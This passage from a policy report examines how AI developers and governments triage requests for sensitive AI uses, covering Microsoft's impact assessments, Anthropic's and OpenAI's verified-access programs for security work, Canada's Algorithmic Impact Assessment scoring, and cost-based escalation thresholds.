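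The trigger on life opportunities is the clearest of the three, because it names things a team can recognise, such as credit, employment, housing and insurance. The injury trigger depends on how the team interprets "significant". The human rights trigger comes with a note that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognised right. A team that took the note literally would answer "yes" every time, so most teams must be applying some narrower test.

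A completed copy from New Zealand shows how this can go wrong. In 2024, Callaghan Innovation, a government agency, worked with Microsoft on GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that answered questions about public services using government websites. In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland answered "No" to all three triggers. Yet when the form asked earlier who decisions would be made about, they had named the users, their families and their businesses. The trigger on life opportunities covers any use that could affect access to social welfare benefits, services or opportunities, and one of the chatbot's suggested opening questions was about which benefits a business owner is entitled to.

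The form did not ask for reasons for these three answers. Later in the form, the team answered "no" when asked whether a requirement for systems that inform decisions applied. It reasoned that the chatbot's answers were not advice and that nobody should base a decision on them alone. That describes how people should use the chatbot, but the trigger on life opportunities concerns what could happen. The team also rated the setting "simple", though Microsoft's example of a simple setting is a controlled research environment. GovGPT was going on a public website, and the team expected that some people might try to break it.

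The released copy looks like a draft, with "[INSERT]" where a list of languages should be and an empty sign-off box. Officials removed the table of possible harms before release. The pilot mostly pointed people to published information, so a reviewer might well have approved it, and one form can't show how often this happens. Whitman and colleagues do not seem to have been hiding anything. They wrote down the relevant fact, but it had no effect because the form relied on their verdict. A routing rule could have escalated the request based on the earlier answer about decisions.

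By 2026, Microsoft was routing its generative AI releases based on answers to what it calls "a small set of fact-based questions". Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand the initial risk of their own product, but it has not published the questions or the routing rules. The change is good evidence that a developer with years of experience came to prefer this approach, but there are no figures showing that it catches more.

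A short factual form can also miss uses that a team would find through discussion. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) told teams to hold at least one session for each activity, with colleagues from different fields, and to list every use they could think of, however outlandish. Its worked example is an imaginary system that predicts how long surgical patients will stay in hospital, intended for allocating beds and scheduling nurses. In the session, the team realises that an insurer could use the predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays, and that staff could use them to turn patients away. The team classes every use as sensitive and submits the system for review.

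Nobody on that team knew an insurer would do this, so a question about known facts would not have revealed it. A form can uncover some of these unforeseen uses by asking who else will be able to see the output. To uncover the others, the developer needs a session like Microsoft's, but it can reserve these sessions for requests where answers on the short form have already shown a possible problem.

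### Checking who is asking

Intake for customers has to establish identity as well as purpose. When a Microsoft employee submits a request, reviewers can look up the person and call their manager, but a customer applying through a website could be anyone. In security work, a bank's own testers and a gang planning to rob the bank might describe the same technical task in the same words.

Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, was for people whose security work Claude was blocking and who believed the work was legitimate under the usage policy. That belief is the applicant's own conclusion, and a criminal can claim it as easily as anyone else. Approval gave a single level of access. As of early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had three tiers, and applicants had to provide more evidence for each.

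| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
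| Evidence besides identity | Description of the security work | Record of security testing | Authority to test such systems; work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | Second proof of identity at sign-in; access keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks; keys replaced weekly | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

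An individual needs a physical government-issued ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator of the organisation's account can apply on its behalf. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer permits long-lived keys.

The evidence for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must show all of the following:

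- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

An in-house team has to prove that its company runs a real security program, for example with a current certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team also gives its name, leader and approximate size, and supports its testers' skill with certificates, public work or a redacted report. Nearly all of these are facts recorded by someone the applicant doesn't control. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and certificate issuers, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

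Applicants for Specialized Access have to list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government. Asking what applicants cannot do with their current access is useful for any request to loosen safeguards, because "we need full access" does not answer the question.

Anthropic can check some of these answers better than others. It can look up a certificate, and its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace's settings meet the tier's requirements. It can't see whether an employer carried out background checks, so it relies on the applicant's word. It also relies on the applicant's word about whether a system's owner agreed to a penetration test, which is the most important question in that work. An in-house team confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the published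 requirements do not include sending Anthropic each approval. A smaller firm may submit one redacted contract, which shows that it has had at least one real client. Anthropic mainly checks what kind of organisation is applying and leaves permission for each job to the applicant. With up to 75 people running tests, it could hardly check every permission at intake. It requires data retention by default so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

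Approval covers work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The applicant explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names the company officer who signs off. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products in which clients can write their own prompts. These questions are well chosen because a trustworthy security firm may have untrustworthy clients.

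If an applicant for one of the two higher tiers already qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest. A hospital's security team can therefore start analysing malware while reviewers check its testers' certificates. This approach works only if the intake form collects separate evidence for each tier. It probably also reduces the temptation to exaggerate, because applicants with urgent defensive work don't have to wait for the whole decision. Microsoft's working group similarly split the police agency's request into three purposes.

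An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons why an organisation might not qualify. For example, its main business may be something other than defence against attacks, or somebody may be able to compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An applicant could meet every listed evidence requirement and still be refused on these grounds, so the intake form needs to ask about them.

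Approval changes only the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards stay on in every tier, and Anthropic handles exceptions to them through its separate life sciences program.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, grew out of a program named Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The tier also determines which models become less restrictive. Blue does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the company's strongest models, and an organisation with Red still needs a further approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's three tiers include the same range of models and differ mainly in the work they allow.

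The first question in the identity section of OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, is whether the applicant is a government entity or is applying in direct support of work for one. This is a good intake question because any contractor can answer it and the answer can change which rules apply. Under an earlier version of the form, extra terms limited approved government users to defensive work for an approved government mission, environment or piece of protected infrastructure.

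OpenAI may also ask about an organisation's security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Anthropic's overview lists which documents would be enough for Red Team Access, but OpenAI's has no such list. Publishing a list helps honest applicants avoid a failed attempt, though dishonest ones can also use it to learn what to forge. That risk seems acceptable when reviewers can check most of the items directly with the registries and issuers they come from.

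For individuals, OpenAI relies heavily on account security. Applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, then register a physical security key and verify their identity. A stolen password alone is then not enough to take over the access. Having a key is not evidence that its owner is honest, which is presumably why completing these steps does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI's earlier form made the answers part of the contract. The customer warrants that they are true and must report material changes, and a false or misleading answer is a material breach. The person signing promises only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. These terms give OpenAI grounds to end a customer's access later. Their effect on the answers depends on whether applicants expect false ones to be discovered.

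Under OpenAI's current terms, Daybreak can't be used for customers or outside users, and such work must go through a separate partner program. Both companies therefore ask early on whether access will stay inside the organisation.

For biology, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. The last requirement lets a reviewer check the stated purpose against a mission that the applicant did not write for the application. If a plant science institute asks for help with a human respiratory virus, even a reviewer who knows little virology can see the mismatch. The requirement would also slow down an institute that was honestly moving into a new field.

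OpenAI's other routes for the life sciences are all designed for institutions. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and takes biosafety and security controls into account. The first principle in *Request access*, OpenAI's form for a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind, is beneficial use, which includes legitimate scientific research. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription does not give access to the model, and laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan.

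Neither company excludes individuals from its cyber program, and this difference from biology is probably deliberate. Many people who find software flaws work alone, while a biologist usually works in a laboratory where someone is responsible for safety, and a reviewer can ask about that person.

### Length, wording and missing answers

Long forms take more staff time than they seem to, because every requester has to fill them in. Suppose a developer receives 2,500 requests a year, about as many as Microsoft's generative AI releases. If each requires a three-hour form, the total is 7,500 hours. If everyone instead answers a ten-minute form, and only the 450 requests it flags go on to the long one, the total is about 1,770 hours. That difference is large enough that most developers should use two stages. But a wrong answer on the short form means that nobody asks the long form's questions,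 so the short form has to cover every trigger.

Questions with fixed answers suit the first stage because software can route requests by their answers and policy staff can tally the answers. They also make requesters state distinctions that they might leave out of a written description. In Microsoft's face recognition case, a choice between "compares with one record" and "searches many records" would have clarified what "checking drivers' identities" meant.

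A multiple-choice question can still ask the requester to make a judgment. Microsoft's template had a box for "simple environment", and the GovGPT team ticked it. A question about who could open the chatbot, with the options "our team", "all staff", "selected customers" and "the public", would have been harder to get wrong. Every form also needs at least one free-text question, because requesters will propose things that the options don't anticipate. Two sentences are enough if they cover who uses the system, for what purpose and where, which are the elements of Microsoft's definition of an intended use.

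Whoever knows the answers should fill in the form, and that is often several people. An engineer knows whether the system can send email, but may have no idea what the client's managers will do with its scores. A salesperson may know the client's plans, but has a financial interest in the sale. In the face recognition case, Microsoft's local Champ gathered the missing facts with the account teams and the customer. The people who wrote the GovGPT assessment were also among those responsible for running the chatbot and deciding on its future. They knew the system well, but it would have helped if somebody less involved had answered the three triggers.

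When a company applies to OpenAI's Daybreak, any user can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. This is sensible because the person who wants the access can describe the work, while somebody with authority over the account takes responsibility for the answers. An internal form could also record who supplied each answer, so that a reviewer knows whom to call. This will matter more as requesters start using AI to fill in forms, since a fluent answer may not have been written by any particular person.

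Many forms handle the answer "don't know" badly. Microsoft told teams in its guide to leave the languages section blank if their system did not process language, so a reviewer can't tell whether a blank means "does not apply" or "nobody answered". OpenAI warns applicants that incomplete information may lead to delay or failure. That warning is reasonable for questions about a person's own identity, but it encourages applicants to guess confidently when asked about a client's future plans.

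Escalating every request that contains a "don't know" is safe, but it sends specialists many requests only because someone was missing a fact. If a form has 12 questions and each independently has a 3% chance of a "don't know", about 31% of requests (1 − 0.97¹²) would be escalated for this reason. Suppose the form first goes to a colleague who should know the missing answers, and two-thirds of the gaps turn out to be harmless. The rate per question then falls to 1%, and the share of requests escalated for this reason falls to about 11%.

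The intake form should include "don't know" as an ordinary option, and choosing it should send the question to a named person who has a few days to answer. If that person can't answer either, the request should be escalated, because a team that can't find out whether its tool will affect hiring, for example, is not ready to launch it.

### A model questionnaire

The eleven questions below are original to this report. They draw on the lists of sensitive uses and the forms already described, and nobody has tested them as a set. One escalating answer sends a request to review. The alternative is to add up points, as Canada's government does with its questionnaire for automated decisions.

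The last two columns apply the questions to two invented requests. In one, an IT manager wants staff to use another firm's tool that records internal meetings and emails a summary to everyone invited. In the other, a home insurer wants a custom tool that reads claims and photographs of damage, then recommends whether to pay in full, pay in part or refuse. The tool would also automatically pay claims under £500 in full.

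| Question | Answer that escalates | Meeting summariser | Claims tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In two sentences, who will use the system, for what and where? | A use that the other answers do not cover | Staff, for notes of office meetings | Claims staff, for deciding home claims |
| 2. Will anyone use the output in deciding about a person's job, pay, education, credit, insurance, housing, healthcare, benefits or legal status? | Yes | Don't know; then yes; no after a change | **Yes** |
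| 3. Will anyone making such a decision sometimes see only the output, without the original material? | Yes | Don't know; then yes; no after a change | **Yes** |
| 4. Could a wrong or late output move equipment, change a medical dose or stop a warning from reaching someone? | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Does the system recognise people by face, voice or body, or infer their emotions? | Searches many records, or infers emotions | No | No |
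| 6. Is a police force, court, prison, border agency, military or intelligence body the customer or a user? | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Is the system meant for children, or for people seeking help with their health or a personal crisis? | Yes | No | No |
| 8. Will it gather information about people, or probe systems, without the agreement of those people or the systems' owners? | Yes | No | Don't know; then **yes** |
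| 9. Which of these can it do without a person's approval: send messages outside the organisation, spend money, change or delete records? | Any of them | Sends messages; none after a change | **Spends money** |
| 10. Does the requester want a default filter or monitoring loosened? | Yes | No | No |
| 11. Does the documentation for the model or tool advise against this use? | Yes | No | No |

Question 3 is meant to catch tools like the one that summarized each of 400 job applications in three lines. Its requester might honestly answer "no" to question 2 because a recruiter makes the decision, but would have to disclose in question 3 that the recruiter never opens most of the applications. Question 9 will probably produce the most false alarms. Microsoft had about 750 agentic releases in a year, and a developer with that many would need to narrow the question, perhaps with a spending limit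 or an exception for records that users can restore.

The meeting summariser looks harmless, and the IT manager can answer most of the questions. The IT manager sends questions 2 and 3 to the personnel department, which replies that managers hold job interviews and disciplinary hearings on the same video system. Somebody could easily decide a dismissal from a summary. The IT manager has the tool disabled for any meeting that the personnel department marks as confidential, and the department agrees to mark all interviews and hearings. The answer to question 9 shows that some invitations include outside guests, who would receive the notes automatically, so the IT manager restricts the emails to staff addresses.

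After those two changes, none of the answers triggers escalated review, and the request can proceed on standard terms with both settings on file. The manager avoided a review by changing the system, which the review would probably have required anyway. But the form would have looked the same if the manager had changed only the answers, so triage should ask for a screenshot of the settings or, better, have an administrator confirm them.

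Microsoft's old template would also have caught the claims tool, because its trigger on life opportunities explicitly includes insurance. Here the factual questions are more useful for informing reviewers than for triggering the review. According to the answer to question 3, claims staff will see a summary and a recommendation, and will open the full file only if the customer complains. Reviewers could require staff to read the file before refusing a claim or paying only part of it. The answer to question 9 is less worrying, because paying a claim in full is the only action the tool can take without approval. Reviewers would still want to know how the insurer recovers mistaken payments.

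The insurer's product manager did not know the answer to question 8 and passed it to the fraud team. That team plans to feed claimants' social media posts into the tool when a claim looks suspicious. This was not in the product manager's two-sentence description. The tool may therefore refuse people partly because of what they posted for their friends, and reviewers need to examine how it would do that first.

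Because the insurer is a customer, the developer also has to check who is applying. It can look up the insurer's registration and licence in public registers, then use the contact details listed there to confirm that the applicant is authorised to act for the insurer. A senior officer should sign the answers, including the one from the fraud team.

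## Where to set the threshold for escalation

Four of the insurer's answers called for escalated review, and the model questionnaire's rule requires only one. A different rule might have let the same tool through without escalation. A developer with good answers still has to choose a threshold, the level of estimated risk at which it escalates a request.

### Four ways to turn answers into a decision

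The simplest rule is to escalate a request if it meets any single trigger, as with Microsoft's three criteria for sensitive uses. Harmless answers elsewhere on the form can't cancel a trigger, and the requester can see exactly why the request went to review. But the rule doesn't account for degree. Under question 9 of the model questionnaire, an agent that can spend $5 gets the same treatment as one that can spend $5 million. A request with several mildly worrying answers also isn't escalated if none of them is a trigger.

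A developer can instead give points for each answer and escalate requests whose total reaches a cut-off. Several small concerns can then lead to a review, but a serious concern can go unreviewed if the other answers are harmless. Suppose each escalating answer in the model questionnaire earns one point and the cut-off is four. The claims tool scores four. Before the fraud team revealed its plan to use social media posts, the tool scored three and would not have been escalated, even though it would recommend refusing people's insurance claims. The developer could fix this by giving four points to any decision about insurance, but that answer would then be a trigger.

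Under a tiered rule, requirements rise in steps. One colleague might check requests in the bottom tier, a specialist might review those in the middle, and a committee might decide those at the top. Anthropic similarly asks for more evidence at higher tiers of its program for security testers. Tiers give the developer options between a full review and none. However, each boundary between tiers is another threshold to set, and the developer still needs triggers, points or judgement to assign a request to a tier.

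Finally, a reviewer can read every request and judge it case by case. A good reviewer will notice combinations that a form doesn't cover. But at half an hour each, 2,500 requests a year would take 1,250 hours, not counting escalated reviews. Reviewers will also disagree with each other, and requesters will find it hard to predict the decisions.

### The dispute over checklists

Frey tried and failed to write a decision tree for Google Cloud, then rejected checklists outright in favour of judging case by case, because no two cases combine the same elements. Frey also thought that alignment with Google's principles was often subjective and impossible to quantify, which is as much an objection to scoring by points as to decision trees.

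The usual reply is that triage is easier because it only determines who looks at a request, and a person can decide afterwards whether to allow it. A rule can escalate every tool affecting hiring without specifying which hiring tools are fair. Google Cloud used a very short checklist of this kind when it reserved deal reviews for custom AI work.

This reply seems right for requests that triage escalates, but it is weaker for the others. A request that nobody reviews proceeds on standard terms, so triage has in effect approved it, and Frey's point about combinations applies in full. For example, software that counts people in camera images is routine in a shop but could be alarming at a political protest. A rule about cameras would escalate both uses or neither, and a rule about identifying individuals would miss both. The developer can add a question about the setting once somebody has thought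 of protests, but Frey's objection is that there will always be another setting that nobody has thought of.

A checklist is therefore safer for sending requests to review than for excusing them from it. A developer can escalate any request that triggers the checklist and have a person read the two-sentence description on every remaining form. Reading 2,000 descriptions a year at one minute each takes about 33 hours.

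*Risk Tiering AI Use Case* (Kaganovich and Chuvakin, 2026), written by Google Cloud staff, recommends a more structured method than Frey did, but for organisations ranking their own uses of AI. The ranking depends on how much the system can do without human approval, whether it follows fixed steps or pursues goals, what data it can reach, and who suffers if it fails. A system that can carry out transactions or end contracts without sign-off is rated critical, and one that only drafts or summarises internal text is low-risk.

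Kaganovich and Chuvakin's examples also show how a reasonable ranking can go wrong. They place automated HR screening among employee-facing tools, whose risk they consider moderate because most of it stays inside the organisation. But rejected applicants are outside the organisation, and both Anthropic and the EU list such tools as high-risk. The tool that cuts 400 job applications to three lines each could also be mistaken for one that only summarises internal text. Kaganovich and Chuvakin warn that their categories of who is harmed are illustrative and depend on the business. Those categories suit a security team worried about damage to its employer, but a developer reviewing sensitive uses also has to count damage to everyone else.

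### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Unlike Microsoft, Canada's federal government publishes the questions, maximum scores and cut-offs it uses to sort its own systems. A developer can study these to see how a points rule works, but the government built the tool for its departments, which have legal duties to the people they serve.

Before scoring a system, departments check whether it is in scope. They must assess systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are those that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only summarise a client's information for an officer who makes the final decision. It excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites, so a department might never have had to complete the questionnaire for a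 Canadian version of GovGPT.

If a system is in scope, the department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide, gave these maximum scores in May 2026:

| Area | Main subjects | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
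| System | Capabilities, builder, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as benefits or immigration | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | | **65** | **169** |
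| Consultations | Colleagues and outside groups consulted | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | | **41** | **77** |

After any deduction for mitigation, the department divides its risk points by 169, and the resulting percentage determines which of four levels the system falls into. Each level has its own requirements, and those below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as of April 2024.

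| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none; brief | Moderate; short-term | High; hard to reverse | Very high; irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | As for Level II | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
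| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As for Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

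A later proposal, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required a public notice and training at every level, and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It kept the most demanding requirements, including a final decision by a human, at Levels III and IV.

Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final result. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A developer could use the same timing, since answers at the design stage are partly predictions.

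The scoring can place a system in Level II, officially "moderate impact", even when the department gives the worst possible answer to every question about what the decision does to people. Developers should avoid copying this weakness. For example, a system that gets all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the type of decision, but none elsewhere, totals 60 out of 169, or about 36%, which is within Level II. A real system would get some points for its data and algorithm, but it would need about 25 more to reach Level III.

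Officials set the weights by judgement. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two members of the team responsible and reports that the team based each question's points on how significant it was compared with the others. Departments had published only 22 assessments by then, nearly half of them for the immigration department's systems. That is probably too few to test the weights against actual harm, even if somebody had recorded it.

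Many of the answers are judgements too. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments rate the likely effect on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, each on a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The GovGPT team had to make the same kind of judgement on Microsoft's template. Departments are at least asked for their reasons on the Canadian form, so a reader can challenge a low rating. They don't have to work with the central team on their answers, but one of its members told Kaye that assessments tend to be more robust when they do.

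The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a system looks safer the less its team knows about it. For example, a system with 91 risk points is at 54%, in Level III. If its team cannot answer three questions worth three points each, it drops to 82 points, or 49%, which is in Level II. On the model questionnaire, by contrast, a "don't know" holds up the request.

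### When mitigation lowers the score

Canada also lets a department deduct 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of the 77. With that deduction, the system with 91 risk points scores 77.35, or about 46%, and falls from Level III to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at 54%. One mitigation point can therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision and whether the deputy head has to approve the system.

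The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its score is just above a cut-off. For example, it moves systems from Level III to Level II if their risk scores are between just over 50% and just under 59%.

The deduction gives departments a reason to plan audit trails and appeals early, and a system that has them will probably do less damage. But a department that earns the deduction through good safeguards may then drop the human decision, which is one of the most important safeguards. The department could also reach 62 points without consulting anybody, since the measures other than consultation are worth 67.

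According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. Kaganovich and Chuvakin would not count a control as mitigation unless software can verify it, and they call a policy that only forbids bad behaviour "governance theater". They also regard a system as effectively autonomous if the person approving its output lacks the time or competence to assess it.

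Their test may be too narrow for sensitive uses, because software can't verify that a benefits office hears appeals fairly. But somebody should check a safeguard before the requester gets credit for it. A developer that borrows Canada's scheme could route requests by the full risk score and let reviewers give credit for mitigation after checking it. Good safeguards would still lead to a quicker review and fewer conditions.

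Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes a system that can find an application eligible but can't refuse it. The system had 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points. On the current scale, the mitigation deduction lowers its score from 34% to 29%, and both scores fall in Level II. Level II would have allowed the system to decide alone, but the department kept every final decision with officers.

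A system for sorting employment insurance work came much closer to a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists it at 30 points, which put it in Level I, with no peer review and no public notice. The department apparently used the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 risk points. According to a comment on GitHub, Level II then began at 32 points, so two more points would have required expert review. The department may have scored the system fairly, but a score this close to a cut-off deserves a second reviewer. A developer could require one for any request within, say, 5% of a boundary.

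### Weighing the cost of review against the harm

A cut-off at 50% is a round number. To derive a threshold from something, a developer can compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Four quantities are needed:

- *p* is the chance that the request will lead to serious harm if nobody reviews it.
- *L* is the size of that harm, in money.
- *r* is the share of the expected harm that a review averts.
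- *c* is the cost of the review, including the cost of delay.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*), but the developer also pays *c*. Review is the cheaper option when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) + *c* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

***p* × *L* × *r* > *c***

So the developer should escalate when *p* is greater than *c* / (*L* × *r*).

Suppose a review takes 20 hours of specialists' time at $100 an hour and the delay costs another $2,000, so *c* is $4,000. Suppose also that the harm would cost $2 million. If reviewers find about 70% of serious problems and their conditions prevent about 70% of the harm from those they find, *r* is about 0.5. The threshold is then $4,000 / ($2 million × 0.5), or 0.4%. With these invented figures, the developer should review any request with more than a 1 in 250 chance of causing the harm.

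The right threshold for escalation is lower than most people would probably guess. A request that is 99% likely to be harmless can still be well worth reviewing, and a reviewer who approves dozens in a row without finding anything serious is not necessarily wasting time.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the harm would cost $200,000, the threshold rises to 4%. If reviews avert only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because tired or overloaded reviewers find less, it doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. If a developer counts only its own losses, and these are a tenth of the total, it will also get 4% and leave many requests unreviewed that could seriously hurt other people. *L* should therefore include harm to applicants, patients, tenants and anyone else affected.

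The rule is more useful for groups of similar requests than for single ones, because nobody can look at one request and tell whether its *p* is 0.3% or 0.5%. If a developer has approved 1,000 internal meeting tools and one led to serious harm, the group is probably below the threshold. New kinds of use have no such record, but a developer can still use the rule to see what it would be assuming if it didn't review them. On the figures above, a developer that lets hiring tools through without review is assuming that fewer than 1 in 250 will cause $2 million of harm, and it should be willing to defend that assumption.

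The same calculation can justify tiers of review. Suppose a quick check costs $400 and prevents 20% of the expected harm. It is worth its cost when *p* is above $400 / ($2 million × 0.2), or 0.1%. A full review costs another $3,600 and prevents another 30%, so it is better than the quick check only when *p* is above $3,600 / ($2 million × 0.3), or 0.6%. Requests with *p* between 0.1% and 0.6% should get the quick check. Adding the quick check raises the threshold for a full review from 0.4% to 0.6%, but fewer requests go unexamined.

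### Why harms to rights usually get triggers

The cost rule works best for losses that people already measure in money, such as a failed payment system or a damaged warehouse, and works poorly for harm to somebody's rights.

Suppose a benefits tool might wrongly refuse 20 people, each of whom would lose $3,000. *L* is then $60,000, and with the same review as before, the threshold is about 13%. For a payment tool that might lose a bank $2 million, the threshold is 0.4%. The developer would have to think harm 33 times as likely from the benefits tool before reviewing it. A rule that measures harm in money therefore gives the least protection to people who have little money, even though they might lose their homes over $3,000 and a $2 million loss would hardly affect the bank.

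The developer could assign a higher value to a wrongful refusal, but the threshold would then depend on the value it chooses. There is no accepted way to value the harm of a wrongful arrest, or of people staying away from a protest because cameras might identify them. The probability of such harms is also hard to estimate from past cases, because people often don't know that a system affected a decision about them and so never complain.

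A trigger avoids both estimates. If anything that affects benefits or policing goes to review, nobody has to put a value on a refused benefit or an arrest. The law also tends to sort uses by category, so a developer needs to identify those categories anyway. Canada's assessment is partly an exception. Its scope test is a trigger based on legal rights, but a department then rates the effect on rights in one of 65 questions, and low scores on the others can outweigh it.

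Triggers can also be expensive. If 200 requests a year involve rights, reviewing them all at $4,000 each costs $800,000, even though some of the requests will be trivial. Triggers work better if they specify particular decisions or acts, such as refusing a benefit or searching for a face among many records. The cost rule can then cover requests that no trigger catches and help decide how thorough each review should be.

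### One caseload at two thresholds

The following example is invented, and later calculations use it too. A developer receives 2,500 requests a year, of which 100 need escalated review.

Three measures describe how well triage works. The catch rate is the share of requests needing escalated review that triage flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of requests not needing escalated review that triage flags. The yield is the share of flagged requests that need escalated review. A "strict" threshold here means that a request must show stronger signs of risk to be escalated, so fewer requests go to review.

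| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 30% |
| Caught, of 100 | 90 | 97 |
| False alarms, of 2,400 | 360 | 720 |
| Total flagged | 450 | 817 |
| Yield | 20% | About 12% |
| Missed by triage | 10 | 3 |

Even at the strict threshold, four out of five reviews are false alarms. This can happen even with good questions, because requests that don't need review outnumber those that do by 24 to 1. Wrongly flagging a modest share of the requests that don't need review produces more false alarms than there are requests that do.

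A developer that uses points can move from one threshold to the other by lowering the cut-off. One that uses triggers has to add more of them or word them more broadly. If ten triggers each wrongly flag 1.6% of ordinary requests, independently of one another, together they flag about 15%, and 22 such triggers flag about 30%. Because each added trigger seems harmless by itself, a form's false alarms can double without anyone having decided that they should.

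Whether the looser threshold is worth it depends on the cost of the extra requests it catches. It adds 367 reviews at $4,000 each and catches seven more requests, so each extra catch costs about $210,000. This is the figure to compare with the $2 million harm. The average cost per catch is much lower, at $34,000, because it spreads the $3.3 million cost of all 817 reviews over 97 correctly caught requests, including 90 that the strict threshold would have caught anyway.

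If a review averts half of a $2 million harm, it saves $1 million whenever that harm would otherwise have happened. The 367 extra reviews therefore pay for themselves if at least 21% of the seven requests would have caused the harm without review. The cost rule gives the same break-even point, since a 21% chance of harm in seven of 367 reviews averages 0.4% per review. The calculation also assumes that reviewers work as carefully on 817 requests as on 450.

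A developer that can't afford the extra reviews may be able to improve the questions instead. Suppose it exempts agents with small spending limits from question 9 and makes a few similar changes, which remove a third of the 360 false alarms without losing any of the 90 catches. Triage then flags 330 requests, and the yield rises to 27%. At $4,000 per review, the developer saves $480,000, which it could use to review 120 requests that scored just below the threshold.

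## What volume and fatigue do to review

A review team has limited hours, so when more requests arrive it has to let them wait or spend less time on each. Reviewers probably would not examine 817 requests as carefully as 450, although the comparison of the two thresholds assumed they would.

### How many requests developers handle

Microsoft has published enough totals to show a trend. Microsoft (2021) counted just over 200 sensitive use reviews between July 2019 and January 2021. In its report of May 2024, Microsoft gave a total of over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023 alone. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, according to Microsoft, with more than 450 in the final year. Subtracting one total from the next gives rough yearly rates:

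| Period | Sensitive use cases | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | 200 | 130 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 400 | 200 |
| 2023 | 300 | 300 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | 550 | 370 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 450 | 450 |

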